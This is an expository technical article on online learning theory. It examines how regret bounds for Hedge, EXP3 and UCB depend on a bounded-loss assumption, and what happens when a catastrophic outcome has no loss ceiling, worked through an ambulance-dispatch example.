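# Bounded-loss assumptions in regret bounds, and outcomes with no loss ceiling

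## Online learning, regret and the bounded-loss assumption

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions. A learner picks an option, incurs a loss that depends on the pick, sees some of what happened, and picks again. The field's main theorems are regret bounds, which limit how much the learner's total loss can exceed the loss from choosing the best single option in every round. Almost all of these theorems assume that the loss in each round lies in a known, fixed interval, usually from 0 to 1. This assumption is uncontroversial when the loss comes from a badly chosen advertisement, but it needs more care when one of the options can kill someone.

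An ambulance service might choose each morning among ten dispatch procedures. Nine differ only in how long patients wait. The tenth is often the fastest, but on a day with the wrong combination of calls it leaves one patient without an ambulance, and the patient dies. In online learning, each day is a round, the service is the learner, the procedures are experts, and the loss is a number measuring how badly the day's choice turned out. The losses can come from any source, including traffic, weather, or an adversary who picks them to make the learner do as badly as possible. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, let the adversary choose the losses even after seeing what share the learner has given to each option.

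### Regret

Write $\ell_t(a)$ for the loss of option $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the option the learner chose. Over $T$ rounds the regret is

$$R_T=\max_{a}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\ell_t(a_t)-\ell_t(a)\bigr).$$

The maximum is reached at the fixed option $a$ with the smallest total loss, which is called the comparator. If the service's patients wait 5,100 minutes in total over a year, and the best single procedure would have kept them waiting 4,700, the regret is 400 minutes. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 called the quantity "loss" and disliked the word "regret" as too charged with emotion. In 1957 James Hannan gave a randomised algorithm for repeated games, with average regret that goes to zero.

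Most guarantees in machine learning require the data, in both training and use, to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Those guarantees no longer hold when the system changes its own environment. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic based on the predictions, the predictions are wrong. The same problem arises in ambulance dispatch, because today's procedure determines where the ambulances will be tomorrow.

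Regret can be defined without assuming that the data come from a distribution, as Orabona shows with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared difference. If the numbers are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the best guess is the mean, which has an expected total loss of $\sigma^2T$ over $T$ rounds. A natural score for the learner is therefore its expected total loss minus $\sigma^2T$, the expected total loss of the best constant guess. Any sequence of numbers, random or not, has a best constant guess, so Orabona drops the distribution and defines regret as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best constant guess for that sequence. Guessing the average of all past numbers has regret of at most $4+4\ln T$ on every sequence, including one that an opponent has built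 to defeat the rule. After a thousand rounds this bound is about 32 in total, or 0.03 per round.

Regret is attractive as a guarantee because it involves no forecast and no model of the world that could turn out to be false. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, liken it to universal data compression, where one code has to do nearly as well as the best code for an unknown source.

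The guarantee is only relative, though, so if all ten procedures are terrible, a service with no regret is terrible too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out a subtler limit in a footnote to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The comparator faces the same sequence of inputs as the learner, even where the learner's own actions caused those inputs. If the learner's choice yesterday left the ambulances on the wrong side of the river, the formula scores the comparator as if its ambulances were there too.

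An algorithm has sublinear regret if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average per round goes to zero. Many authors call such an algorithm "no-regret", although its total regret can still grow without limit. Suppose the service does as well as the best procedure except for one extra death on each of days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its regret is sublinear, but it has had twelve extra deaths by the end of ten years, and they never stop. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) proves the same point for control systems. It also proves a worse result, that the loss in single rounds can grow without limit while the average regret still goes to zero.

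### What the learner sees

A learner has full information if it sees the loss of every option after each round. Seldin's example is the stock market, where the day's prices show how any portfolio would have done. With bandit feedback (named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine), the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, as a doctor sees only the outcome of the treatment she gave.

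An ambulance service that can replay the day's calls through a good simulator, once for each procedure, has nearly full information. Without a simulator, it has bandit feedback and can only find out whether a procedure kills people by using it. Plaut and colleagues make this criticism of online learning in general, because most of its algorithms try every behaviour to see what happens.

### Hedge

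The standard algorithm for full information is Hedge. Freund and Schapire introduce it with a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him, dividing his stake among them according to how well each has been doing. Every expert $i$ carries a weight $w_i$. After each round Hedge multiplies the weight by a number between 0 and 1 raised to the power of the expert's loss,

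$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\beta^{\ell_i},\qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

and an expert's share in the next round is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Many authors write $\beta=e^{-\eta}$ and call $\eta$ the learning rate. An expert's weight then depends only on its total loss so far, and a larger $\eta$ means a faster reaction.

This example has two rounds, three experts and $\beta=1/4$, so a loss of 1 multiplies a weight by 1/4 and a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by 1/2.

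| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in round 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Loss in round 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight after round 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share in round 2 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Loss in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Share in round 3 | 29% | 57% | 14% |

The learner's loss is 0.5 in the first round. Its loss in the second is 0.64, because it had moved towards expert A just before A did badly. Its total loss is 1.14. The best expert in hindsight is B, with a total loss of 0.5, so the regret is 0.64.

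A gambler who splits his stake among his friends loses the weighted average of their losses. A dispatch service that must commit to one procedure draws it at random, using the shares as probabilities, so its loss equals that average only in expectation. The usual theorem about Hedge therefore bounds the expected regret over the learner's own random draws.

Seldin proves that with losses between 0 and 1, $K$ experts and the learning rate $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/T}$, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. For ten procedures and 365 daily rounds, this is 41, or 0.11 per day. With bandit feedback, EXP3, a close relative of Hedge that estimates the losses it cannot see, has a bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$, or about 130 for the year. The full-information bound depends on the number of experts only through a logarithm, so using a hundred procedures would raise it only from 41 to 58.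 For the two-round table above, the bound is 2.1, but regret over two rounds cannot exceed 2 when losses are at most 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true but rules nothing out. With three experts, the bound first falls below the largest possible regret at three rounds.

### Losses between 0 and 1

The proof of the Hedge bound uses the upper limit on the losses. Freund and Schapire assume that losses are bounded and so, "without loss of generality", lie in $[0,1]$. If every loss lies between $a$ and $a+M$, subtracting $a$ and dividing by $M$ puts the losses in that interval. The subtraction lowers the learner's and the comparator's totals by $aT$ each, so the regret doesn't change, and the division shrinks the regret by a factor of $M$. Running Hedge on the rescaled losses and multiplying the resulting bound by $M$ gives a bound of $M\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ on the original regret.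 In the ambulance example, if waits can run from 0 to 60 minutes, the service's excess over the best procedure is at most 60 × 41, or about 2,460 minutes a year, which is less than seven minutes a day.

Authors still commonly assume that losses are bounded. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Bounds for Online Linear Optimisation on $\ell_p$ Balls* (2026) assumes losses of size at most 1 and, if the known limit $M$ is larger, divides the losses by $M$. This is "without loss of generality" only if a finite $M$ exists and the learner knows it before the first round. The paper also proves that, with no limit on the size of the losses, no deterministic learner can both attain the paper's best rate and keep pace with follow-the-leader, the rule of always playing whatever would have been best so far.

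One can also clip losses to fit the interval. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026), a method for tracking a best expert that changes over time, divides each raw loss by a chosen scale $c$ and counts anything above 1 as 1. This keeps the weights stable when the data contain spikes, but Hu states that the guarantee then covers the clipped losses and not the raw ones. If the ambulance service sets $c$ at 60 minutes, a death and an hour's wait both count as a loss of 1, so a learner can have very low regret on the clipped losses while it keeps choosing a procedure that causes deaths.

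### Four ways the assumption can fail

The range may be known but enormous. Suppose the service counts a death as a million minutes of waiting and sets $M$ to that. The theorem still holds, but the bound for the year is now 41 million minutes, which allows an excess of forty-one deaths over the best procedure. That excess stays the same however many minutes the service assigns to a death, because the number multiplies both the bound and the loss from each death. At the learning rate the theorem prescribes, a loss of the full size $M$ cuts an expert's weight by about 11 per cent. If the tenth procedure kills a patient on the first day, its share falls from 10 per cent to about 9, and the differences in waiting time among the other nine are now too small to change their weights noticeably.

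If the service knows which procedure is the dangerous one, it can do better by using an algorithm that Orabona describes for experts of very different scales. The regret against each expert then depends mainly on that expert's own range, with only a logarithmic penalty for the ratio between the largest and smallest ranges, and the dangerous option starts with a tiny share. However, the service needs a correct list of ranges in advance.

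Often nobody has such a list. Some finite $M$ exists, but the service has never seen the tenth procedure fail and doesn't know how large the loss would be, so it can't rescale losses by dividing by $M$. Range-adaptive algorithms don't need to know the range in advance. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) survey them in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* and find that their regret bounds typically carry an extra term about as large as the biggest loss that occurred, which means the learner discovers the range by incurring that loss.

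Random losses can also have a finite mean but no maximum. Waiting times in a flood or a citywide power cut might be like this, with rare days exceeding any limit one names. Expected regret is still finite, and it can be bounded if another condition on the losses replaces the ceiling $M$. Moulin and colleagues assume only that the expected square of each loss is at most some number $\theta$, which the learner need not know. With full information, they obtain expected regret of order $\sqrt{\theta T\log K}$. Losses that never exceed $M$ in size satisfy this condition with $\theta=M^2$, which gives the familiar bound as a special case.

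Last, the loss may be infinite in expectation, or may end the process. If an option has an infinite expected loss in some round, any learner that gives it any share has an infinite expected total. If the comparator's total is infinite too, the regret is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If an outcome ends the process, the problem is that the sum in the definition of regret runs to round $T$, and a learner that has run out of money, or that the authorities have shut down after a death, never reaches that round. Plaut and colleagues argue that the aim of sublinear regret "implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible", since it permits any number of mistakes, however harmful, as long as average regret goes to zero.

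Whether the tenth procedure belongs here or under the enormous known range depends on whether anything the service does later can make up for the death, which mathematics can't settle. If nothing can, averages are the wrong thing to control. Plaut and colleagues therefore define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, multiply these probabilities, and require subconstant regret, meaning that the total regret, not just the average, goes to zero as $T$ grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adopts the same standard. Requiring only the average to vanish is much weaker. A learner that runs a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of catastrophe in each round has an average risk that goes to zero as $T$ grows. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a 1 per cent chance each time, and the probability of getting through all of them is about 2 in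 $10^{44}$.

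## How the loss range enters a regret bound

The loss range $M$ enters the derivation of Hedge's regret bound in two places, the inequality that controls a single round and the learning rate, which the learner has to fix before the first round. Dividing every loss by $M$, running Hedge and multiplying the bound by $M$ also gives a correct result, but it doesn't show which step needs the range.

From here on, the example has $K=10$ options and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, or about 27 years of one round each morning for the ambulance service. Routine losses lie between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe has loss $M$.

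### Hedge with the range left in

Let every loss lie in $[0,M]$. Write $L_t(i)$ for the total loss of option $i$ up to round $t$, $L^*$ for the smallest total after all $T$ rounds, and $p_t(i)$ for the share that Hedge gives option $i$ in round $t$. The learner's expected loss in that round is $\hat\ell_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$, and its expected total is $\hat L$. Each of the $K$ options starts with weight 1, so the weights sum to $W_0=K$ at the start and to $W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$ after round $t$. The proof bounds $W_T$ from below and above.

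The lower bound is easy. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, which here is the weight of the best option, so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*-\ln K .$$

For the upper bound, take one round at a time. Each weight shrinks by its own factor $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$, so the sum shrinks by the average of those factors under the learner's shares:

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)} .$$

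Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random numbers in a bounded interval, relates this average to the learner's expected loss:

$$\ln\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}\;\le\;-\eta\,\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2M^2}{8}.$$

The loss range enters the bound through this line. A random number in an interval of width $M$ has variance at most $M^2/4$, which a fair coin toss between the two endpoints attains. The correction is $\eta^2/2$ times this maximum variance.

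Without a ceiling on the losses, no such inequality can hold. Suppose an option with a 10 per cent share suffers a loss of size $x$ while the others lose nothing. The learner's expected loss is $x/10$, which grows without limit as $x$ grows. The left-hand side never falls below $\ln 0.9$, or about −0.105, because the loss can remove at most that option's tenth of the total weight. Once $x$ is large, increasing it further raises the learner's expected loss but barely changes the weights.

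Adding up the $T$ rounds, comparing the result with the lower bound and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\hat L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}.$$

De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, keep the two terms apart throughout their analysis. The first is the price of not knowing which option is best, and it has nothing to do with the size of the losses. The second adds up the single-round corrections, and it contains the range squared. A small $\eta$ makes the first term large and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

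$$\eta=\frac1M\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat L-L^*\le M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}} .$$

In the example, the bound is $107M$, half the bound $M\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ that the ambulance service used before. The figure of 41 extra deaths a year therefore falls to about 20.

Seldin first proves the weaker version and leaves the sharper one as an exercise. He replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality $e^{-x}\le 1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for every $x\ge0$. The second term of the bound is then $\eta/2$ times the sum, over all rounds, of the average squared loss under the learner's shares. Up to this point, the proof requires nonnegative losses but no ceiling. He uses the ceiling only at the end, when he replaces each squared loss with its largest possible value. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) quotes an even looser version, with $\eta TM^2$ as the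 second term, which comes to $303M$ in the example. The constant depends on how careful the proof is, but all three bounds contain the factor $M$.

### Choosing the learning rate

In the example, $\eta$ is $0.043/M$, so a catastrophe multiplies an option's weight by $e^{-0.043}$, a cut of about 4 per cent, whatever $M$ is. An option needs about 16 more catastrophes than another before its weight falls to half of the other's.

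Routine losses have less effect on Hedge's weights when $M$ is larger, because the learning rate has to be small enough for the largest loss that might arrive. If $M=1{,}000$ and one option loses 1 in every round while another loses nothing, the worse option still has 65 per cent of the better one's weight after 10,000 rounds.

A learner that tunes $\eta$ for a guess $G$ when the true range is $M$ has the bound

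$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{8}}\,\Bigl(G+\frac{M^2}{G}\Bigr).$$

Guessing the loss range wrong by a factor of ten in either direction makes the regret bound about five times larger than it would be with the correct range. If a service tunes for routine losses ($G=1$) and then meets catastrophes of size 1,000, its bound is 54 million. This bound is vacuous because the total loss cannot exceed 10 million.

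*Unconstrained Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2023) describes the same difficulty for learners whose decisions and losses can both be arbitrarily large. Such a learner has no "frame-of-reference" for the size of a loss except in hindsight, so an adversary can make it play too greedily or too cautiously. Range-adaptive algorithms avoid guessing $M$ but have a drawback of their own.

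### No algorithm does much better

Every learner's worst-case regret grows with $M$, not only Hedge's. Suppose that in every round a fair coin toss decides, separately for each of $K$ options, whether its loss is 0 or $M$. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every learner has an expected total loss of $MT/2$. The comparator is the option with the lowest total loss. As Seldin explains, its expected total loss is below $MT/2$ by an amount that approaches $M\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ as $T$ and $K$ grow. This matches the upper bound for Hedge, including the constant, and Seldin calls such a match "an extremely rare case".

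A limiting result does not give a bound for ten options. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, prove a version for finite numbers of rounds and options, but their explicit formula only becomes positive with tens of thousands of options. For ten options, one can calculate the gap directly. The number of bad tosses in 10,000 has a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of ten such numbers is on average about 77 below the mean. Every learner's expected regret is therefore about $77M$. Because this is an average over the random losses, each learner has at least that much regret on some fixed sequence. The best possible guarantee for the example lies between $77M$ and $107M$.

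A learner that doesn't randomise does far worse. Orabona points out that an adversary who can predict the learner's choice can assign the full loss to that option and none to the rest. The learner then has a catastrophe in all 10,000 rounds. These catastrophes are divided among the ten options, so at least one option has had no more than 1,000.

### Bandit feedback

With bandit feedback, EXP3 runs Hedge on estimates of the losses. If the learner chose option $i$ with probability $p_t(i)$, it estimates the loss of $i$ as

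$$\tilde\ell_t(i)=\frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)},$$

and it sets the estimate for every other option to 0. The estimate is right on average, because the inflated values make up for the zeros in rounds when the learner chose something else. But its range is $M/p_t(i)$, not $M$. A catastrophe on an option with a 1 per cent share enters the calculation as a loss of $100M$.

Hoeffding's lemma doesn't help here, because the shares can become arbitrarily small and so the range of the estimates has no fixed limit. Seldin's longer proof still works, because it needs only the average squared estimate under the learner's shares. One factor of $p_t(i)$ cancels in that average, so its expected value is at most $KM^2$ per round. This gives a regret bound of $M\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, or $679M$ in the example. Seldin also gives a lower bound of order $M\sqrt{KT}$ for every algorithm with this feedback, so the factor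 $M$ remains here too.

In the example, EXP3 would use $\eta=0.0068/M$. A catastrophe on an option with a 10 per cent share cuts that option's weight by about 7 per cent, while one on an option with a 1 per cent share cuts it by half. EXP3 therefore sharply reduces the weight of a seldom-used option that fails, but only after the failure has happened. The original version of EXP3, which works with rewards, also mixes in some uniform random choice, so every option, including a dangerous one, keeps a minimum probability in every round.

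UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is the standard family of algorithms for the case where each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. UCB1, the version Seldin analyses, tries every option once and from then on picks the one with the best optimistic estimate. In terms of losses, this estimate is the option's average loss so far minus

$$M\sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2n}},$$

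where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried it. This width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a relative of the lemma, and it is proportional to the range because a few draws reveal little about the mean of a quantity that might occasionally be enormous. If $M=1{,}000$, then by the end of the run an option with 1,000 tries still has a width of about 118. Routine losses differ by at most 1, so UCB1 goes on rotating among the safe options without learning which is fastest. It would need about 14 million tries of an option to bring the width down to 1.

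An option that fails with probability $q$ at each use has an average loss about $qM$ higher than a safe option's. Seldin's theorem, rescaled to a loss range of $M$, limits the number of times UCB1 chooses the risky option to roughly $6\ln T/q^2$. This limit doesn't depend on $M$, because the difference in average loss and the confidence width are both proportional to $M$. With $q=0.1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the limit is at most about 5,500 uses, which would produce about 550 catastrophic failures on average.

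### From regret to catastrophes

Any regret bound translates into a number of catastrophes. Let $C$ be the learner's expected number of them and $C_i$ the number that option $i$ would have had. Routine losses are never negative, so the learner's expected total loss is at least $MC$. Option $i$ loses at most 1 in each routine round, so its total is at most $MC_i+T$. If the regret is at most $R$, the first total exceeds the second by no more than $R$, and

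$$C-C_i\;\le\;\frac{R+T}{M}.$$

This holds for every option $i$, including the one with the fewest catastrophes.

Because $R$ is $107M$, the right-hand side is $107+10{,}000/M$. It is 207 when $M=100$, 117 when $M=1{,}000$, and about 107 when $M$ is a million. The $10{,}000/M$ term covers the catastrophes that the learner might accept in exchange for better routine results. The 107 comes from learning and, like the 41 deaths a year under the weaker bound, is the same for every $M$. If $R$ were a fixed number, a large enough $M$ would bring the whole right-hand side as close to zero as one liked.

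A bound of 107 extra catastrophes in 10,000 rounds allows one every 93 rounds. Over a million rounds the bound is 1,073, or one every 932. The rate falls because regret is sublinear, but the total keeps growing. Even short runs leave room for a whole extra catastrophe. With two options, the bound $M\sqrt{(T/2)\ln 2}$ is $1.02M$ at $T=3$. With ten options it is $1.07M$ after a single round, which is more than the largest possible loss in one round.

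All these figures are expected values over the learner's random draws, and the actual values can be higher. The difference is usually bounded with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* states alongside the Hedge bound. The inequality limits how far a sum of random steps strays from its expected value, given a ceiling on the size of each step, which here is again $M$. In the example, the learner's actual loss is within $272M$ of its expected loss with a probability of 95 per cent, and this margin is larger than the regret bound.

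### When one option never fails

The lower bound of $77M$ comes from an unusual setting in which half the options fail in every round and nearly 5,000 people die even under the best procedure. Real catastrophes are rare, and some option often avoids them. Suppose instead that one of the ten options fails in every round, the others never fail, and the options are otherwise equal. With the same learning rate, the expected number of catastrophes under Hedge is then about 2.5 over the whole run, because the bad option's share dwindles within the first hundred rounds or so.

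Small-loss bounds capture this. They replace the number of rounds with the comparator's total loss, so the guarantee is stronger when some option does well. In the notation where Hedge multiplies a weight by $\beta$ for a loss of size $M$, the proof uses the inequality

$$\beta^{x}\le 1-(1-\beta)x\qquad\text{for } 0\le x\le1,$$

with $x$ equal to the loss divided by $M$. On that interval the curve $\beta^x$ lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. For $x>1$ it lies above the line and the inequality fails, so this proof needs the ceiling as well. The rest goes as before and gives

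$$\hat L\;\le\;M\,\frac{\ln K+k\ln(1/\beta)}{1-\beta},$$

where $kM$ is the total loss of the best option. Abernethy, Warmuth and Yellin, in *Optimal Strategies from Random Walks*, quote this bound (with $M=1$) and the result of choosing $\beta$ well, which is a total loss of at most

$$M\bigl(k+\sqrt{2k\ln K}+\ln K\bigr).$$

The bound's form is close to the best possible. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that the optimal regret in the related game of predicting yes or no is of order $\sqrt{k\log K}+\log K$.

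Now suppose the best of the ten options never has a catastrophe but has a routine loss of up to 1 in every round. Then $k$ is at most $10{,}000/M$, and dividing the small-loss bound by $M$ gives an upper bound on the learner's expected number of catastrophes.

| Cost of a catastrophe, $M$ | Extra catastrophes, worst-case bound | Catastrophes if the best option has none, small-loss bound |
|---|---|---|
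| 100 | 207 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 108 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 107 | 2.5 |

Here a larger $M$ does help. It makes the routine losses negligible, so the learner can react much more strongly. With $M=1{,}000$, the standard choice of $\beta$ cuts an option's weight by 40 per cent after one catastrophe, compared with 4 per cent before. But the last column levels off at $\ln 10$, or 2.3, which is the value when the comparator has no loss at all.

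To choose $\beta$ this way, the learner needs a good estimate of $k$ in advance. De Rooij and colleagues give a bound for an earlier algorithm that requires neither $k$ nor the range in advance. The last term of that bound is $39M\ln K$ for three or more options. With ten options and a perfect comparator, this equals the loss from about 90 catastrophes.

The improvement also depends on where zero lies in the range. For losses between $a$ and $b$, *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) gives a small-loss bound of order $\sqrt{(b-a)(L^*-Ta)\ln K}$, so the comparator's total loss $L^*$ has to be close to the lowest possible total, $Ta$. If a procedure can save as many lives on a good day as it loses on a bad one, losses run from $-M$ to $M$. An option with a total loss of zero is then in the middle of the range, and the bound is no better than the worst-case one.

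### How many mistakes an adversary can force

For the cleanest case, where losses are either 0 or $M$ and one option never fails, Abernethy and colleagues have the exact answer. The optimal learner picks uniformly at random among the options that have not yet failed. The optimal adversary makes one of these fail in each round, until a single option is left. With ten options, the probability that the learner is on the failing one is 1/10 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, and so on up to 1/2, so the expected number of catastrophes is

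$$\frac1{10}+\frac19+\cdots+\frac12\approx1.93 .$$

No learner can do better, because when $m$ options are left, at least one has a share of $1/m$ or more, and the adversary can pick that one. The small-loss bound of 2.3 was therefore close to the lowest achievable value. A learner that doesn't randomise can have nine catastrophes, one on each option except the last.

A learner can make fewer mistakes by combining its experts' advice. Suppose ten forecasters announce each morning which of two bridges will be open, and one of them is always right. An ambulance sent to the closed bridge arrives too late. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the forecasters who have never been wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of those forecasters were also wrong, and it drops them. Ten become at most five, then two, then one, so it makes at most three mistakes. With $K$ forecasters,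 it makes at most $\log_2K$ mistakes, rounded down.

An adversary can force all three mistakes on any learner that doesn't randomise. It splits the remaining forecasters as evenly as it can between the two bridges, waits for the learner to choose a bridge, and closes it. At the end, one forecaster has still been right every time. This is an instance of a theorem Nick Littlestone proved in 1988. The theorem applies to any set of prediction rules and uses trees of yes-or-no questions in which every path from top to bottom agrees with at least one rule. The greatest depth of a complete tree of this kind is exactly the smallest limit on mistakes that a non-random learner can guarantee.

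Randomising at best halves the number of mistakes. Filmus and colleagues prove that the optimal randomised learner's expected number of mistakes is half the average depth of a path whose turns are decided by coin tosses, again for the best possible tree. With ten forecasters the average depth is 3.25, so the optimal learner expects about 1.6 mistakes.

### The first mistake

The learner has no information before the first round. Its ten shares add up to 1, so at least one option has a share of 10 per cent or more. If that option fails in the first round, the probability of a catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. In the two-bridge example, where the forecasters are evenly split and a coin toss decides which bridge is closed, the probability is 50 per cent for every learner.

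This argument depends on what the learner knows, not on Hedge or the inequalities used to analyze it, so a sharper analysis can't change its conclusion. In these games, the only sign that an option is dangerous is that it fails, and the learner may be using it when it first does.

The regret bound can be much smaller if the learner knows from outside the game which option is dangerous. Suppose the learner knows that nine options have losses of at most 1 and that the tenth may lose a million. With the algorithm that Orabona describes for experts of different scales, the regret against any of the nine is at most 844, with no factor of a million. By the conversion above, the expected number of catastrophes is then at most $(844+10{,}000)/1{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.01. The algorithm achieves this by giving the dangerous option an initial share of about one in a million.

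*Prediction strategies without loss* (2010) shows how to combine $K$ strategies so that the learner does almost as well as one of them, chosen in advance, while keeping a regret bound against all the others. For any small $Z$, the loss relative to the chosen strategy is at most of order $ZM\sqrt T$, and the regret against the best strategy is of order $M\sqrt{T\log(K/Z)}$. With $Z$ at one in a billion, the first quantity is about a ten-millionth of a catastrophe over the whole run, and the second is only about three times its value for ordinary Hedge. The service therefore needs to be certain of only one safe procedure, such as the one it has used for years. If it has no such procedure, it could still avoid the first mistake by declining to act, where that is possible.

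### Moderate losses that can be repaired

Most uses of Hedge involve no outcome comparable to a death, and the bound works well for them. Suppose the worst outcome of a dispatch procedure is an ambulance breakdown that harms nobody and costs 20 units to repair. The bound of $107M$ is then 2,146 units over 27 years, or 0.21 a day, compared with routine losses of up to 1 a day. The service can set this amount aside. The bound holds for every sequence of traffic, weather and breakdowns, and it requires no forecast of how often ambulances fail.

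The learner also still learns about routine differences. If one procedure is better than another by half a unit a day, the ratio of their weights doubles about every 650 days. With $M=1{,}000$, each doubling would take 32,000 days, which is longer than the run.

In the example, the bound keeps average regret per round below 1 as long as $M$ is less than about 93. Above that, the learner could pick the slowest safe procedure every day while the comparator always has the fastest, and the bound would still hold. In general the threshold is $\sqrt{2T/\ln K}$, so running four times as long doubles the size of loss that a service can treat as moderate, provided that it can absorb each such loss and keep operating.

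## Giving a catastrophe a finite loss

A finite $M$ makes a regret bound possible, and it also determines how many routine losses are as bad as one catastrophe. Suppose policy A keeps a spare ambulance at the base, which adds 0.1 to every day's loss, and never leads to a catastrophe. Policy B has no spare. Its loss is zero on ordinary days, but each day it has a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. B's expected loss is $M/1{,}000{,}000$ a day, which is lower than A's whenever $M$ is below 100,000.

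For one service over 10,000 days, B's chance of a catastrophe is about 1 per cent. A hundred such services have a million rounds between them, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

A learner that picks B in every round has zero regret against B on every sequence of losses, and it runs the same 63 per cent risk.

Raising $M$ above 100,000 makes A the better policy in expectation, but it doesn't make Hedge choose A. With $M$ at a million, B's expected loss is ten times A's. Hedge tuned for that range and a million rounds has a learning rate of about $2.4\times10^{-9}$, so A's total extra loss of 100,000 changes the ratio of the two weights by about 0.02 per cent, and a catastrophe changes it by about 0.2 per cent. Hedge therefore uses B in about half of all rounds, with a 39 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

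Regret also penalises caution. In 37 per cent of runs B never fails, and B is then the best policy in hindsight however large $M$ is. A learner that always plays the safe policy, A, has a regret of 100,000 in those runs, or 0.1 per round, so its regret isn't sublinear on every sequence.

### Rescaling, capping and utility

Authors may divide losses, cap them or pass them through a utility function to make them fit a fixed range. The table shows the average loss per round for policies A and B after each operation, for a catastrophe with a loss of 50,000 and for one with a loss of a million.

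| Operation on each round's loss $x$ | A | B, catastrophe of 50,000 | B, catastrophe of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 (B better) | 1 (A better) |
| Divide by 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000005 (B better) | 0.000001 (A better) |
| Cap at 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 (B better) | 0.01 (B better) |
| Square | 0.01 | 2,500 (A better) | 1,000,000 (A better) |
| Level off towards 10,000: $x/(1+x/10{,}000)$ | 0.1 | 0.008 (B better) | 0.01 (B better) |

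Division changes only the units. It preserves the ranking of all policies, including risky ones, and the ratio of any two expected losses.

Capping preserves comparisons between policies whose losses never exceed the cap. It also preserves the number of times a loss exceeds the cap, but not the size of the excess. In the table, a catastrophe of a million counts the same as one of 50,000, and B ranks better in both cases. A regret bound then covers only the capped values, as with Hu's clipped losses.

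Under a utility function, a larger certain loss still counts as worse than a smaller one, but the ranking of gambles can change. Economists usually assume that utility is a concave function of wealth, such as the logarithm, so that each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before. Squaring the losses has this effect and makes A better in both cases. A utility function that levels off has the opposite effect on very large losses, because beyond some point further damage hardly counts. Utility can be both concave throughout and bounded below only if losses have an upper limit, as they do when people can lose only what they have.

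A nonlinear transformation of the losses also changes what their total means. For ten daily losses of 1, the sum of the squares is 10, but the square of the sum is 100. Regret algorithms work with sums over rounds, so we can infer little about the utility of the whole run from a bound on squared daily losses. Squaring also turns a range of $M$ into a range of $M^2$, and the Hedge bound grows in proportion.

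### Spreading one catastrophe over many rounds

Any fixed loss becomes negligible on average if the process runs long enough. A catastrophe assigned a loss of one million adds 100 to the average loss per round over 10,000 rounds, 1 over a million rounds and 0.001 over a billion. Sublinear regret describes this average as $T$ grows, so no single finite loss counts as irreparable under that criterion.

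In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) model a learner that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. A loss of size $T$ in one round, where $T$ is the number of rounds, is irreparable in the sense that it alone makes the regret of that run linear. But they concede that any given loss stops being irreparable in this sense once $T$ is large enough. They suggest modelling catastrophes as states the learner can never escape, which remain irreparable however long the horizon is.

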